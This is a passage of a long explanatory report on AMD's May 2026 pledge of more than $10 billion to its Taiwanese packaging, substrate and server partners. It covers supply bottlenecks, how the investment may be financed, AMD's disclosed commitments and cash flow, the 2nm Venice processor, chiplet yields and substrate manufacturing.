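# AMD's $10 billion commitment to Taiwan's AI supply chain

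## How an AI chip is made and what AMD announced in May 2026

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), of Santa Clara, California, designs processors and graphics chips and pays other companies to make them. Many of those companies are in Taiwan. On 21 May 2026, AMD announced more than $10 billion of investments across what it calls the Taiwan ecosystem, which includes the island's chip packagers, circuit-board makers and server builders. AMD (2026) said in its press release that the money is meant to expand its partnerships and scale up advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon so closely that data moves between them almost as if within one chip. AMD gave no breakdown of the sum and no timetable. In the legal notice at the end of the release, it listed the investment among its forward-looking statements, which are plans and expectations that US law gives a company some protection for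 if they turn out wrong.

AMD named two packaging projects. The first is the Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB), in which small silicon bridges connect neighbouring chips inside one package. AMD is developing it with ASE, a Taiwanese packaging and testing firm, and ASE's unit SPIL (Quartz, 2026). The second is a version of the same bridge made on large panels instead of round wafers. AMD has qualified this version with Powertech (PTI), another Taiwanese firm, meaning it has passed the tests required before production. AMD calls it the first of its kind in the industry. AMD tied the bridge to Venice, the code name of its sixth-generation EPYC server processor.

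All this supports Helios, AMD's design for a full rack of AI computers. The rack is a tall cabinet that holds accelerators, server processors and the networking between them. In May, AMD expected customers to start installing Helios in the second half of 2026, in deployments drawing several gigawatts of electrical power.

### One accelerator, from design to rack

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. AMD's accelerators are its Instinct graphics processors (GPUs). In its May release, AMD called the Helios accelerator the MI450X, but the one it launched for Helios on 23 July 2026 is called the MI455X, according to AMD's product page. This chip is a good example to follow because it passes through nearly every kind of company in the supply chain.

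**Design** is the step AMD does itself. AMD is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips but owns no chip factory, or "fab". Nvidia, the market leader in accelerators, is also fabless. AMD's engineers work out the circuits and produce the patterns a factory needs to make them. For the MI455X, they designed several different pieces of silicon, called chiplets, which act as a single chip once joined in a package. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* counts eight compute chiplets, which do the arithmetic, and two larger ones beneath them that hold fast local memory and route data. Other chiplets beside these handle traffic in and out of the package. According to AMD's page on the MI400 series, this split allows each function to be optimised separately. It also reduces waste in manufacturing, because a speck of dust ruins one small chiplet instead of a whole large chip.

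**Wafers.** The patterns go to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. AMD's foundry for advanced products is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Avcioglu (2026), in *AMD to invest over $10B in Taiwan to scale AI chip infrastructure*, calls the world's largest contract chipmaker. The foundry builds the circuits layer by layer on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of a chiplet. The MI455X combines chiplets from two generations of TSMC's process, named 2 nanometre and 3 nanometre. A smaller number means a newer generation with more transistors in the same area.

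Some of the chiplets on any wafer do not work. The foundry or a packaging company tests each one with probes while it is still on the wafer, and then a saw separates them. Only working chiplets should go further, because each later step adds to their cost.

**Packaging** joins the pieces into one accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes the order of assembly. Four compute chiplets go on top of each of the two larger ones by hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of stacked chips directly, without solder. These two stacks then go side by side, next to two input-output chiplets and twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM comes from separate manufacturers and consists of memory chips stacked vertically and placed close to the processor to feed it data quickly. A layer of very fine wiring underneath connects all of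 these parts, which is called 2.5D packaging. The finished accelerator has 320 billion transistors.

Many chip designers give this work to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, a contractor that packages and tests chips for others. ASE, SPIL and Powertech are OSAT companies. The MI455X accelerator, however, uses CoWoS-L, a 2.5D method developed by the foundry, TSMC, rather than a contractor's technology. In its May announcement, AMD said the bridge projects with ASE, SPIL and Powertech are for the Venice processor, which sits in the same rack as the MI455X but has a different package.

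**Substrate.** The joined silicon sits on a substrate, a small board of fine wiring that carries power and signals to the package, because it is too delicate and its contacts are too fine for it to sit directly on an ordinary circuit board. Specialist board makers such as Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus make substrates. AMD sometimes buys them itself and supplies them to the companies that package its chips. After a final round of testing, AMD can sell the accelerator.

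**Server and rack.** Customers need accelerators built into servers to train or run large models. A contract server maker, or original design manufacturer (ODM), designs and builds servers that other companies sell or use under their own names. It mounts accelerators and processors on boards, fits the boards into trays with power and cooling, and slides the trays into a rack. A Helios rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators and 18 Venice processors, according to *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026). The finished rack may carry the name of another company, such as Lenovo, HPE, Dell or Supermicro. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, expected these companies, among others, to begin delivering Helios systems in the last quarter of 2026.

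### Why AMD depends on all of them

AMD designs the main chips and the rack but manufactures no part of either. This saves it the cost of building factories but limits its control over how much it can sell, as AMD acknowledges in its annual report for 2025, filed in February 2026.

AMD is most dependent on its foundry, TSMC, which makes every wafer for its processors and GPUs at 7 nanometres or below, including all its current leading products. AMD's other large wafer supplier, GlobalFoundries, makes older, coarser generations of chips and could not replace TSMC. AMD has more choice in packaging. Two joint ventures with Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese company, do most of it, and AMD also lists SPIL and another Taiwanese firm, King Yuan Electronics. Memory, substrates and some kinds of package come from a limited number of suppliers, and certain equipment and materials come from only one.

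AMD's contracts give it only limited protection against supply problems. It has long-term purchase commitments with some suppliers and has made advance payments to some, usually to secure future capacity. But it buys many manufacturing services order by order, and in those cases the supplier owes it nothing beyond the orders already placed. The same factories also serve AMD's competitors. In its annual report, AMD warns that a manufacturer could put other customers first, raise prices at short notice, demand large prepayments or cut deliveries. These warnings appear under risk factors, where companies list what might go wrong, and AMD does not claim that its suppliers are doing all of this. But an industry-wide memory shortage with rising prices, one of the risks listed, had already begun when AMD filed the report.

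Changing suppliers is slow because the new manufacturer has to learn to make the product. AMD warns that such a move may cause delays, lower yields (the share of pieces that work) or poorer performance. So a fabless company that is short of capacity can rarely get more within the same year. It has to arrange capacity in advance, which is the ordinary business reason for investing in suppliers before the orders exist.

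### The scarcest step sets the output

Every accelerator needs its wafers, its packaging and its memory, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Suppose that in some month AMD can get wafers for 100 accelerators, packaging for 60 and memory for 80. Then

output = min(100, 60, 80) = 60.

AMD can ship 60 accelerators. Chiplets for another 40 wait in storage, already paid for, along with memory for 20.

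Suppose AMD now pays for more capacity. If it buys wafers for 50 more accelerators, output stays at 60 and the pile in storage grows. If it buys 20 more units of packaging instead, output rises to 80. Memory then becomes the limit, so another 20 units of packaging would sit idle. Raising output from 60 to 100 would take 40 more units of packaging and 20 more of memory at the same time. The value of an investment at one step therefore depends on capacity at the others, which an outsider usually cannot see.

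Yield losses make the problem worse towards the end of the chain. If one package in ten fails, the original 60 accelerators become 54, and the good chiplets and memory in the six failed packages are lost too.

The same rule applies to whole racks. AMD could fill 100 Helios racks with 7,200 accelerators, but if it had only 900 Venice processors, it could complete only 50. A new way of packaging a server processor can therefore affect accelerator sales, even though the accelerator does not use that packaging.

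AMD was short of supply in 2026. Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026) reported that Su acknowledged in November that the company had more demand than it could meet. It is harder to tell which step was limiting supply. Su told reporters in Taipei on 6 October that AMD needed more advanced wafer capacity and was working closely with memory makers to secure enough supply, according to AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). A fuller account of the same visit, 聯合新聞網's *蘇姿丰：台灣對全球半導體「絕對關鍵」對AMD「非常非常關鍵」*, reports that she described working with TSMC, packaging partners and substrate makers together to raise supply. Companies used to plan capacity one or two years ahead, but AMD was now discussing needs three to five years out so that new capacity at the different steps would arrive together. This fits the arithmetic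 above and suggests that AMD did not regard packaging as its only constraint.

### The partners AMD named

AMD named eleven companies in the release, and all except Wistron supplied a statement for it. The table follows the order of production.

| Partner | Kind of company | Role in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | Packaging contractor | Developing and qualifying the wafer-based EFB with AMD |
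| SPIL | Packaging contractor, a unit of ASE | Developing and qualifying the wafer-based EFB with AMD |
| PTI (Powertech) | Packaging contractor | Qualified the panel-based EFB with AMD |
| Unimicron | Substrate maker | Advanced substrates for complex packages |
| Nan Ya PCB | Substrate maker | Substrates for advanced packaging |
| Kinsus | Substrate maker | Substrates for advanced packaging |
| AIC | Server and rack hardware maker | Mechanical design of the Helios rack and its compute trays |
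| Sanmina | Contract manufacturer, listed by AMD as an ODM | Building Helios systems |
| Wiwynn | Contract server maker | Building Helios systems |
| Wistron | Contract server maker | Building Helios systems |
| Inventec | Contract server maker | Building Helios systems |

Some summaries of the announcement put AIC in the wrong group. For example, Evertiq's *AMD commits more than $10 billion to Taiwan AI supply chain* (2026) lists it with the substrate and circuit-board makers, but in the release, AIC's chairman described work on the rack and the trays.

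Sanmina is an American company based in San Jose, California, while the other ten are Taiwanese. Its inclusion fits AMD's reference to partners "in Taiwan and globally", and AMD and Sanmina already had close ties. In 2025, AMD announced an agreement to sell Sanmina the manufacturing business of ZT Systems, a server company that AMD had acquired. Sanmina's inclusion is also a reason not to assume that every company on the list will receive part of the $10 billion, since AMD named them as partners in the work but did not state that each would receive money.

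TSMC makes the wafers for both Venice and the MI455X, but it is not among the eleven. It appears in a separate release from the same day, in which AMD (2026) announced that Venice had begun its production ramp in Taiwan on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, with plans to produce it later at TSMC's factory in Arizona. AMD also said that it uses TSMC's packaging across its AI and data-centre products. Press reports tended to combine the two announcements. Focus Taiwan's *AMD unveils US$10 billion Taiwan AI investment* (2026) covered both under one headline, and although it kept the two statements separate, a reader could easily conclude that the $10 billion was for 2-nanometre wafers. Neither release supports that reading or rules out that some of the money goes to TSMC.

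No memory manufacturer is on the list either. Avcioglu's report includes high-bandwidth memory integration among the technologies the investment will support, but AMD's release mentions it only as an existing strength on which the new work builds. Of the three supplies in the worked example, the named partners cover only packaging, not wafers or memory.

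## Where the ten billion dollars goes and how much is known

AMD gave no breakdown or timetable for the $10 billion, and did not say in its May release whether the money was new or included contracts it had already signed. It is also a little unclear whether all the money is AMD's, because the company announced investments "across the Taiwan ecosystem", which could describe a total that includes the suppliers' own spending.

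In Taipei the next day, Lisa Su told reporters that AMD would "coinvest" with partners to have capacity ready for sales from late 2026 through 2029 (Wang, 2026, *AMD to promote packaging ecosystem*). AMD gave this period only in speech, and it refers to when the capacity should be available. AMD could pay earlier, while suppliers are building, or later, as they deliver.

At a forum that day, Su also spoke of investing jointly with several Taiwanese companies in advanced packaging, substrates, testing capacity and rack-level integration, for a total of more than $10 billion, 魏 reported in *蘇姿丰：半導體與AI進入高速成長期 台灣是技術落地的中心*. Taken literally, that total includes the partners' money, but Wang and other reporters treated the whole sum as AMD's. If partners matched AMD dollar for dollar, AMD's own share would be about $5 billion.

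AMD may not have fixed how much goes to each technology. Su told reporters that AMD was investing in EFB capacity while making sure it had enough CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method. She said EFB development was at an early stage and that AMD would keep allocating between the two as demand changed.

Press reports made the plan look more specific than it was. As with memory integration, the release mentions hybrid bonding and rack design only as existing strengths and gives no sums for them. Avcioglu listed both rack-scale systems and memory among the things the investment would support, but Su's spoken list included only racks. MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026) also inflated the plan's size in its headline, while its text only repeats the $10 billion pledge.

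### How a chip designer invests in its suppliers

A company that owns no chip factories can pay for factory capacity in several ways. These differ in who loses money if demand for AI chips falls and in where the spending appears in the company's accounts.

The simplest arrangement is a purchase commitment. AMD promises to buy a minimum quantity of wafers, substrates or packaging, and the supplier relies on that promise to build the capacity with its own or borrowed money. AMD need not pay anything on signing. If demand then falls, AMD still has to pay for the minimum or pay a penalty, so it bears the loss up to that quantity and the supplier bears the loss on any capacity beyond it. Until the goods arrive, the commitment normally stays off AMD's balance sheet, and AMD discloses the total in a note to its accounts. If AMD expects to lose money on goods it is bound to buy, it has to record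 that loss immediately.

With a prepayment, AMD pays a supplier in advance for later deliveries. This helps a supplier that cannot easily borrow enough for a new production line. AMD takes on the risk that it will not need the goods or that the supplier will fail before delivering them. AMD records the prepayment as an asset on its balance sheet, with the part it expects to use within a year under prepaid expenses and the rest under other non-current assets.

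AMD can also buy machines, such as testers built for its own packages, and put them in a supplier's factory. If the machines stand idle, AMD has to write down their value, while the supplier loses the work but hasn't paid for the equipment. AMD reports these purchases under property and equipment, together with what it buys for its own laboratories and offices.

If AMD buys shares in a supplier, the supplier never has to repay the money. AMD records its stake as a long-term investment and shares any loss with the other shareholders in proportion to that stake. Nvidia chose this method for the $3.5 billion investment it announced in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, according to 聯合新聞網's *龔明鑫：台企業渴望赴美投資 短短3個月增200億美元* (2026).

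AMD has long part-owned packaging ventures with Tongfu, a Chinese company. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator for the period to 27 June, lists its stakes in affiliates of this kind at $302 million. AMD bought $1.2 billion of services from them in the first half of the year, mostly assembly, testing and packaging. It had also financed one of them with a $100 million loan, repayable in October 2026.

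In joint development, AMD pays for knowledge instead of capacity. AMD and a packaging company each assign engineers, run trials and test the results, as AMD is doing on EFB with ASE and SPIL. Each side usually bears its own costs. AMD records its share immediately as research and development expense, so it has no asset to write down if customers never order the product. AMD spent $4.9 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, but it does not report how much of that went to packaging.

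### A prepayment worked through

One contract can combine several of these methods, which makes it hard to say how large the contract is. Suppose AMD wants 3 million processor packages over three years at $500 each. The packaging company needs a new line costing $600 million and can raise only half of that. AMD pays the other $300 million in advance, and the packaging company takes $100 off the bill for each package until it has credited the full $300 million. These figures are invented, but prepayments commonly work this way.

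| | Packages delivered | Value at contract price | Credit used | Cash paid by AMD | Prepayment left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On signing | 0 | $0 | $0 | $300m | $300m |
| Year 1 | 1 million | $500m | $100m | $400m | $200m |
| Year 2 | 1 million | $500m | $100m | $400m | $100m |
| Year 3 | 1 million | $500m | $100m | $400m | $0 |
| Total | 3 million | $1,500m | $300m | $1,500m | |

If all goes well, AMD pays $1.5 billion, the same as the packages would have cost without the prepayment. Its extra cost is the interest it gives up by paying early, about $22.5 million at 5% a year with deliveries spread evenly. In return, the packager builds a line it could not otherwise have afforded, and AMD has a claim on the output.

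Suppose demand collapses after the first year, and AMD takes 400,000 packages in the second year and none in the third. It has used $140 million of its credit and has $160 million left. Who loses that money depends on the contract. If the packager must refund unused credit and still has the cash, it takes the loss. If the credit expires, AMD writes off the $160 million.

AMD loses another $640 million if the contract also requires it to buy a million packages every year, because it then owes the remaining $400 on each of the 1.6 million packages it did not want. The purchase commitment raises the amount at risk from the $300 million prepayment to the entire value of the contract.

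The size of this investment could plausibly be stated as the $300 million AMD advanced, the $600 million line the two companies built together, or the $1.5 billion in purchases AMD agreed to make. AMD has not explained which kind of figure its $10 billion is. If it is total purchases, the announcement would be much less remarkable, because AMD spends a great deal on manufacturing anyway. Its cost of sales, excluding charges from past acquisitions, was $9.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Not all of that went to Taiwan, but ordinary purchases there could easily pass $10 billion over several years.

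### What AMD had already committed by June

AMD's purchase commitments are the best available check on how much of the plan was new. As of 27 June 2026, AMD had $30.3 billion in unconditional commitments, which are contracts it cannot cancel without significant penalties. Earlier totals come from OpenCapital, a site that compiles company financial data.

| Date | Total commitments | Due in the rest of 2026 | Due after 2026 |
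|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $9.4bn | | |
| September 2025 | $12.1bn | | |
| March 2026 | $25.7bn | $18.3bn | $7.4bn |
| June 2026 | $30.3bn | $17.4bn | $12.9bn |

The total more than doubled between September 2025 and March 2026, rising by $13.6 billion before AMD announced anything about Taiwan. OpenCapital has no figure for December, so it is unclear how much of the increase came before the end of 2025. AMD was already signing contracts on a larger scale than the Taiwan plan, so some of the $10 billion may consist of deals it had already made, though the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

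AMD's commitments rose by another $4.6 billion in the quarter that included the announcement. The new contracts were worth more than that, because AMD was also receiving goods and paying off old commitments. The amount due after 2026 grew by about $5.5 billion, which is a better measure because AMD would have had little reason to settle those bills by June.

Even if the whole $5.5 billion increase were for the Taiwan plan, which is unlikely given what else the total contains, it would be only a little over half of the announced sum. The rest could be contracts signed before the spring, contracts still to come, spending in another form, such as prepayments, or the partners' own money.

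AMD's commitments are mainly for wafers, substrates and components, but also include cloud computing capacity, software and technology licences. AMD does not split the total by type or country. It does not list packaging services among the main items, although packaging is the main purpose of the Taiwan plan. Although described as "unconditional", some of the cloud commitments shrink if the cloud provider cuts the capacity or sells it to someone else.

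Under its payment schedule, AMD owed $5.5 billion for 2027, $2.9 billion for 2028 and $2.5 billion for 2029. The total of $10.9 billion is close to the figure announced for Taiwan and covers three of the years Su mentioned, but the match is probably a coincidence because the payments include wafers, cloud capacity and licences.

### How much cash had gone out

Commitments are promises to pay later. Three lines in AMD's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 could include money it had already spent on suppliers' capacity.

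| Cash used | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prepaid expenses and other assets | $377m | $991m |
| Purchases of property and equipment | $494m | $1,197m |
| Purchases of long-term investments | $358m | $844m |

All three lines more than doubled. The first would include prepayments to suppliers, but it would also include other assets, and it is a net figure. If AMD paid a supplier $500 million and used up $200 million of older credit, only $300 million would show. The second line covers AMD's equipment everywhere, whether in its own buildings or at a packager in Taiwan. The third includes stakes in young technology companies that may have nothing to do with manufacturing.

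The three lines total about $3.0 billion for the whole company. Taiwan's share was presumably much smaller, so AMD had probably not spent most of the $10 billion on prepayments, equipment or share purchases by the end of June, five weeks after the announcement.

After the quarter ended, AMD also committed to invest up to $5.0 billion, subject to certain conditions, and expects to make the investments through its 2028 financial year. There is no good reason to count these commitments as half of the $10 billion. Although the dates overlap with the Taiwan plan, AMD disclosed the commitments alongside its stakes in private companies and did not name the recipients there.

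Foreign investors put $13.9 billion into Taiwan between January and July 2026, economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said in September, according to 聯合新聞網. Micron, the American memory maker, accounted for $7.5 billion of this by converting debt in its Taiwanese unit into shares, which leaves $6.4 billion for all other foreign investors. AMD therefore cannot have put $10 billion into Taiwan as foreign investment of this kind by July. Purchase contracts and prepayments would not normally count in these figures, so the plan could still be well under way in those forms.

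AMD had the means to pay, with $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In May, when it announced the commitment, it also replaced a $3.0 billion bank credit line with one of $5.0 billion and raised the limit on its short-term borrowing programme from $3.0 billion to $5.5 billion. It had not drawn on either by the end of June, and it did not link either change to Taiwan.

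Besides its commitments to suppliers, AMD had signed leases, mainly for data centres and other property, that had not yet begun and would cost $4.5 billion over their terms. After June it added data-centre leases worth another $9.5 billion. It had also guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of lease payments by commercial partners, which it would have to cover if they defaulted. If demand for AI fell, AMD might have to pay for packages it didn't need and for its partners' empty data centres in the same year.

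### Why cash flow fell in the third quarter

AMD's profit almost doubled to $2.43 billion in the three months to 26 September. But its free cash flow, the cash a business generates after paying for equipment and buildings, fell 64% from a year earlier to $554 million, according to aktiencheck.de's *AMD: Umsatz im dritten Quartal steigt um 45 Prozent* (2026).

About 60% of the fall in free cash flow came from day-to-day operations, which brought in $1.20 billion, down from $1.79 billion a year earlier. The other 40% came from higher capital spending. Subtracting free cash flow from operating cash flow gives capital spending of about $650 million for the quarter, up from roughly $260 million a year earlier.

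AMD's operations should have produced much more cash, given its profit. That profit was after a $1.1 billion non-cash charge for a change in the value of share warrants. Depreciation, amortisation and payments to staff in shares also reduce profit without using cash, and they averaged about $1.3 billion a quarter in the first half. Adding these back, and removing a $555 million tax benefit and small investment gains, gives a little over $4 billion, but AMD's operations brought in only $1.2 billion. By this rough estimate, about $3 billion went into inventory, unpaid customer invoices, advances to suppliers and similar items, or into paying off bills.

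Growth probably explains much of this. AMD expected revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to about $17 billion in the fourth, and it has to pay for many of the chips before customers pay for the finished products. The timing of AMD's payments may also have contributed. Its unpaid bills to suppliers and others grew by $2.2 billion in the first half, which raised its cash flow, and paying some of them over the summer would have lowered it.

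New prepayments for capacity could also have contributed to the drop in free cash flow, but the headline results do not separate them from the other causes, so the drop is weak evidence that AMD had started spending the Taiwan money. The drop was not a sign of financial strain either, since AMD ended the quarter with $8.7 billion more cash than debt, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)*.

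### The promise to increase the sum

Su returned to Taipei on 6 October and said that the $10 billion plan was on schedule and that AMD would raise the amount. 聯合新聞網's *超微喊加碼台灣！CEO蘇姿丰閃電來台 唱旺AI需求* (2026) noted that she did not say by how much.

Reports differed slightly on how firm the increase was. *超微蘇姿丰訪台密會台積電 證實在台百億美元投資將加碼* (吳, 2026) reported that AMD had already decided on it, while 聯合新聞網 quoted Su describing it as something AMD was going to do. In both accounts, her reason was that AMD had raised its supply during 2026 but demand had grown faster.

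Her claim about the schedule is hard to check because AMD has published no yearly targets for spending or capacity. An increase will be just as hard to measure without a breakdown of the original sum. AMD could raise the total by adding a supplier, extending existing contracts for another year or counting a wider range of purchases.

Her meetings that day are a small hint of where more money might go. Besides TSMC, she met with the server makers Foxconn and Quanta and the computer brands Acer and Asus. AMD named none of the five as partners in its May release. But some of them are AMD's customers as well as its partners, so a meeting is not evidence of an investment.

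The longer planning period that Su described, three to five years instead of one or two, matters more for suppliers. A packaging company that builds a line in 2027 needs work for it well into the next decade to earn back the cost. At the end of June, AMD's firm purchase commitments of all kinds were only $1.5 billion for 2030 and $0.6 billion for all later years. AMD may have signed longer contracts since then. If AMD has only discussed its future needs with a supplier, the supplier bears most of the risk that the orders will not come.

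## Two-nanometre wafers from TSMC and the substrates under the chips

More packaging capacity is useful to AMD only if it can also get enough wafers and substrates. In its second release of 21 May 2026, on the start of Venice production in Taiwan, AMD called Venice the first high-performance computing product to enter production on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. That is a narrower claim than being the first 2-nanometre chip, because TSMC says volume production began in 2025. Phone chips also use the process, so AMD competes with phone companies for wafers.

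### What the 2-nanometre process changes

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through another, the channel. In TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, the channel is an upright fin, and the gate covers it on three sides. At very small sizes, some current leaks past the gate even when the switch is off, which wastes power and produces heat.

For its 2-nanometre process, N2, TSMC replaced the transistor's fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wrapped the gate all the way round each one. This gate-all-around design gives the gate better control of the channel and reduces leakage, according to Tom's Hardware.

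TSMC says its 2-nanometre process can run chips 15% faster than its 3-nanometre process at the same power, or at the same speed on 30% less power, and fits over 15% more transistors in the same area. Designers can also choose a balance between speed and power savings. Server processors with hundreds of cores are usually limited by heat, so the power saving probably matters more to AMD than the extra speed.

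The largest Venice model has 256 cores, a third more than the 192 of its predecessor, Turin, and each core in the dense version has twice as much fast local memory. A 15% gain in density can't make room for all of that, so AMD must have used more silicon per processor, which means more wafers and probably a larger package.

### How AMD builds Venice

The 256-core model has eight compute chiplets, each with 32 cores and 128 megabytes of cache, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores*. A core runs its own stream of instructions, and cache is the fast memory beside it. Two more chiplets handle traffic to main memory and other devices, and small silicon bridges link the chiplets. The largest Venice has 203 billion transistors, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores*.

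TSMC makes the compute chiplets at 2 nanometres and the two input-output chiplets at 6. Input-output circuits have to drive signals over long wires, so they shrink little from one generation to the next. AMD would therefore gain little by putting them on its most expensive wafers. The split saves scarce 2-nanometre capacity but doesn't reduce AMD's dependence on TSMC, which makes both kinds of wafer.

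AMD also uses the 2-nanometre process for its MI455X accelerator, so it has to divide those wafers between accelerators and server processors. This helps explain why Lisa Su said in October that AMD needed more advanced wafer capacity.

Venice is a family of processors, and AMD is releasing it in stages:

| Version | Most cores | Main use | Sales begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP7 | 256 | AI agents, and servers that control accelerators | Third quarter of 2026 |
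| SP8 | 128 | Ordinary business servers, telecoms | First half of 2027 |
| 9006X | 96 | Simulation and other work that needs a large cache | Second half of 2027 |
| LP ("Verano") | Not disclosed | Controlling accelerators in the next Helios rack | Second half of 2027 |

AMD has code-named the last of these Verano rather than Venice, although it belongs to the same EPYC generation. TSMC will make it on N2P, an improved version of the process, according to ASCII.jp's *AMD、Zen 6アーキテクチャを採用する次世代サーバー向けCPU「第6世代 EPYC（コードネーム：Venice）」を発表* (2026).

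Venice took about half a year to go from production ramp to general sale. AMD announced the ramp in May, and Su told analysts that revenue shipments began in the third quarter, as IT之家's *AMD 苏姿丰官宣 EPYC Venice 处理器已赚钱出货，首批 OEM 整机第四财季上市* (2026) reported. In November AMD announced general availability of the SP7 version. By then server makers were shipping systems, and Microsoft and Oracle were preparing to rent them out through their clouds.

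### Why AMD makes small chiplets

Small chiplets waste less silicon than large chips, and a simple formula shows how much less. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, then a chip of area A has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is

yield = e^(−A × D),

where e is about 2.718. Yield therefore falls exponentially with area. If a chip of one square centimetre has an 80% chance of being good, a chip of two square centimetres has only a 64% chance.

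Suppose a processor needs eight square centimetres of silicon, which AMD could order as one large chip or as eight one-square-centimetre chiplets. A wafer has room for 80 large chips or 640 chiplets. The sizes and defect densities here are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar figures.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, large chip | Yield, chiplet | Processors per wafer, large chip | Processors per wafer, chiplets |
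|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 95% | 54 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 90% | 36 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 82% | 16 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 67% | 3 | 54 |

Chiplets give four times as many processors per wafer at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, but only about 40% more at 0.05. A new process usually starts with many defects, which fall over time, so small chiplets help most in the first year or two. They are partly why AMD could move a product this large to 2 nanometres so early.

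AMD gains from using chiplets only because it can find the bad ones before assembly and throw away one square centimetre at a time instead of eight. If it picked eight chiplets at random, the chance that all were good would be 0.82⁸, or 20%, the same as the yield of the large chip.

The real advantage is smaller than the table shows, partly because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large chips untouched than the formula predicts. The maker of a large chip can also switch off a faulty core and sell the rest. AMD switches off cores in chiplets too. From the cache size of one 16-core Venice model, xpu.pub infers that it has four chiplets, each with only four of its twelve cores active. AMD does this to give each core more cache, but the same method can save a chiplet with a broken core.

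Chiplets also need extra circuits to communicate with one another, and the packager has to join them. If the joining fails in 5% of packages, the 65 processors become 62. That is still far more than the 16 from large chips, provided AMD can get the packaging.

### Why AI agents need server processors

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a software bug. The model, running on accelerators, reads the code and proposes a change. A server processor then opens a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can't damage anything else, and builds and tests the software there. The results go back to the model, which may try again many times. Accelerators are good at doing the same calculation on a lot of data at once, but they are poorly suited to building and testing software, which involves frequent branching and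 waiting.

AMD (2026) divides the demand into three jobs. Some processors run the sandboxes. Others, called host nodes, sit beside the accelerators and keep them supplied with data. The rest do the same work as before agents existed, running the databases, websites and business software that agents now use. Meta's Muse is an example of the first job. It needs server processors to run virtual machines and long independent tasks, according to DonanımHaber's *AMD'nin veri merkezi gelirleri ikiye katlandı, hisseleri yükseldi* (2026).

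ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports that, according to AMD, AI data centres are moving from one processor for every four accelerators to one for each. The Helios rack still has the old ratio, with 18 Venice processors for 72 accelerators, so a customer would have to add 54 processors elsewhere to reach one to one. AMD has designed a separate rack for this, called Helion. Its densest version has 73,728 threads, equivalent to 144 of the largest Venice chips at 512 threads each, which is enough to bring two Helios racks up to the new ratio.

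The ratio comes from a company that sells both kinds of chip. It surely varies a lot between customers, since a service that only answers short questions needs few sandboxes. AMD's estimates of how many agents Venice can run are also rough, because they count available threads instead of measuring real agents at work.

Sales are better evidence. AMD had forecast that its server sales would grow by more than 80% in the third quarter of 2026, and sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). Venice had only just begun to ship, so most of this growth probably came from older processors. Agents may not explain all of it, because AMD was also well ahead of Intel, its main rival in server processors. Su expects server revenue to double again in 2027, according to Asianet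 Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026).

### How makers build a substrate

Each of those processors needs a substrate to spread out its connections, because the chip's contacts are roughly a tenth of a millimetre apart, while those on a server's circuit board are closer to a millimetre apart.

The maker starts with a core, a stiff sheet of resin and glass cloth with copper on both faces. It drills holes through the core and plates them with copper so that current can pass from one side to the other. Then it presses a thin insulating film onto both faces, hardens it with heat and burns tiny holes in it with a laser. It plates copper into the holes and onto the surface in the pattern of the wires. The maker repeats the process from the film onward, adding one layer to each side every time. Eight rounds on a core with two copper layers give a board with 18 layers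 of wiring.

A larger package needs more substrate layers because more wires have to run out from under the chips without crossing. The SP7 version of Venice has 16 memory channels, up from 12 in Turin, and 96 fast links to other devices. It also draws up to 600 watts, which at about one volt is some 600 amperes, and the substrate needs whole layers of copper to carry that current.

A substrate twice as long and twice as wide has four times the area, and if it also has twice as many layers, it takes about eight times as much of the factory's work. Substrates with more layers are also more likely to fail. If each layer has a 99% chance of coming out right, 90% of ten-layer substrates are good, but only 82% of twenty-layer ones. The maker can't build the layers separately and keep the good ones, as AMD does with chiplets, so a fault in the last layer wastes all the work beneath it. AMD avoids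 large pieces of silicon by splitting its processors into chiplets, but it still needs one large, unbroken substrate.

### Why large substrates bend

A substrate shrinks more than the silicon soldered to it as the two cool after soldering. Silicon changes length by about 3 parts in a million per degree, and a typical substrate by about 15. If both cool by 200°C, a 50-millimetre span of silicon shrinks by 0.03 millimetres and the substrate beneath it by 0.15. The difference of 0.12 millimetres is about the distance between two contacts. The solder keeps the two from sliding past each other, so the package bends.

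For a given curvature, the height of the bend grows with the square of the width, so a board twice as wide rises four times as far from flat. Some contacts may then fail to touch, and others may crack as the chip heats and cools in use.

Makers can limit the bending with a thicker core or with glass cloth that expands very little. 吳 reported that Unimicron's customers have been adding layers to the core for this purpose, and that more of them also want components embedded in it. As a result, multilayer cores have become the main bottleneck in Unimicron's expansion.

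### The film and the glass cloth

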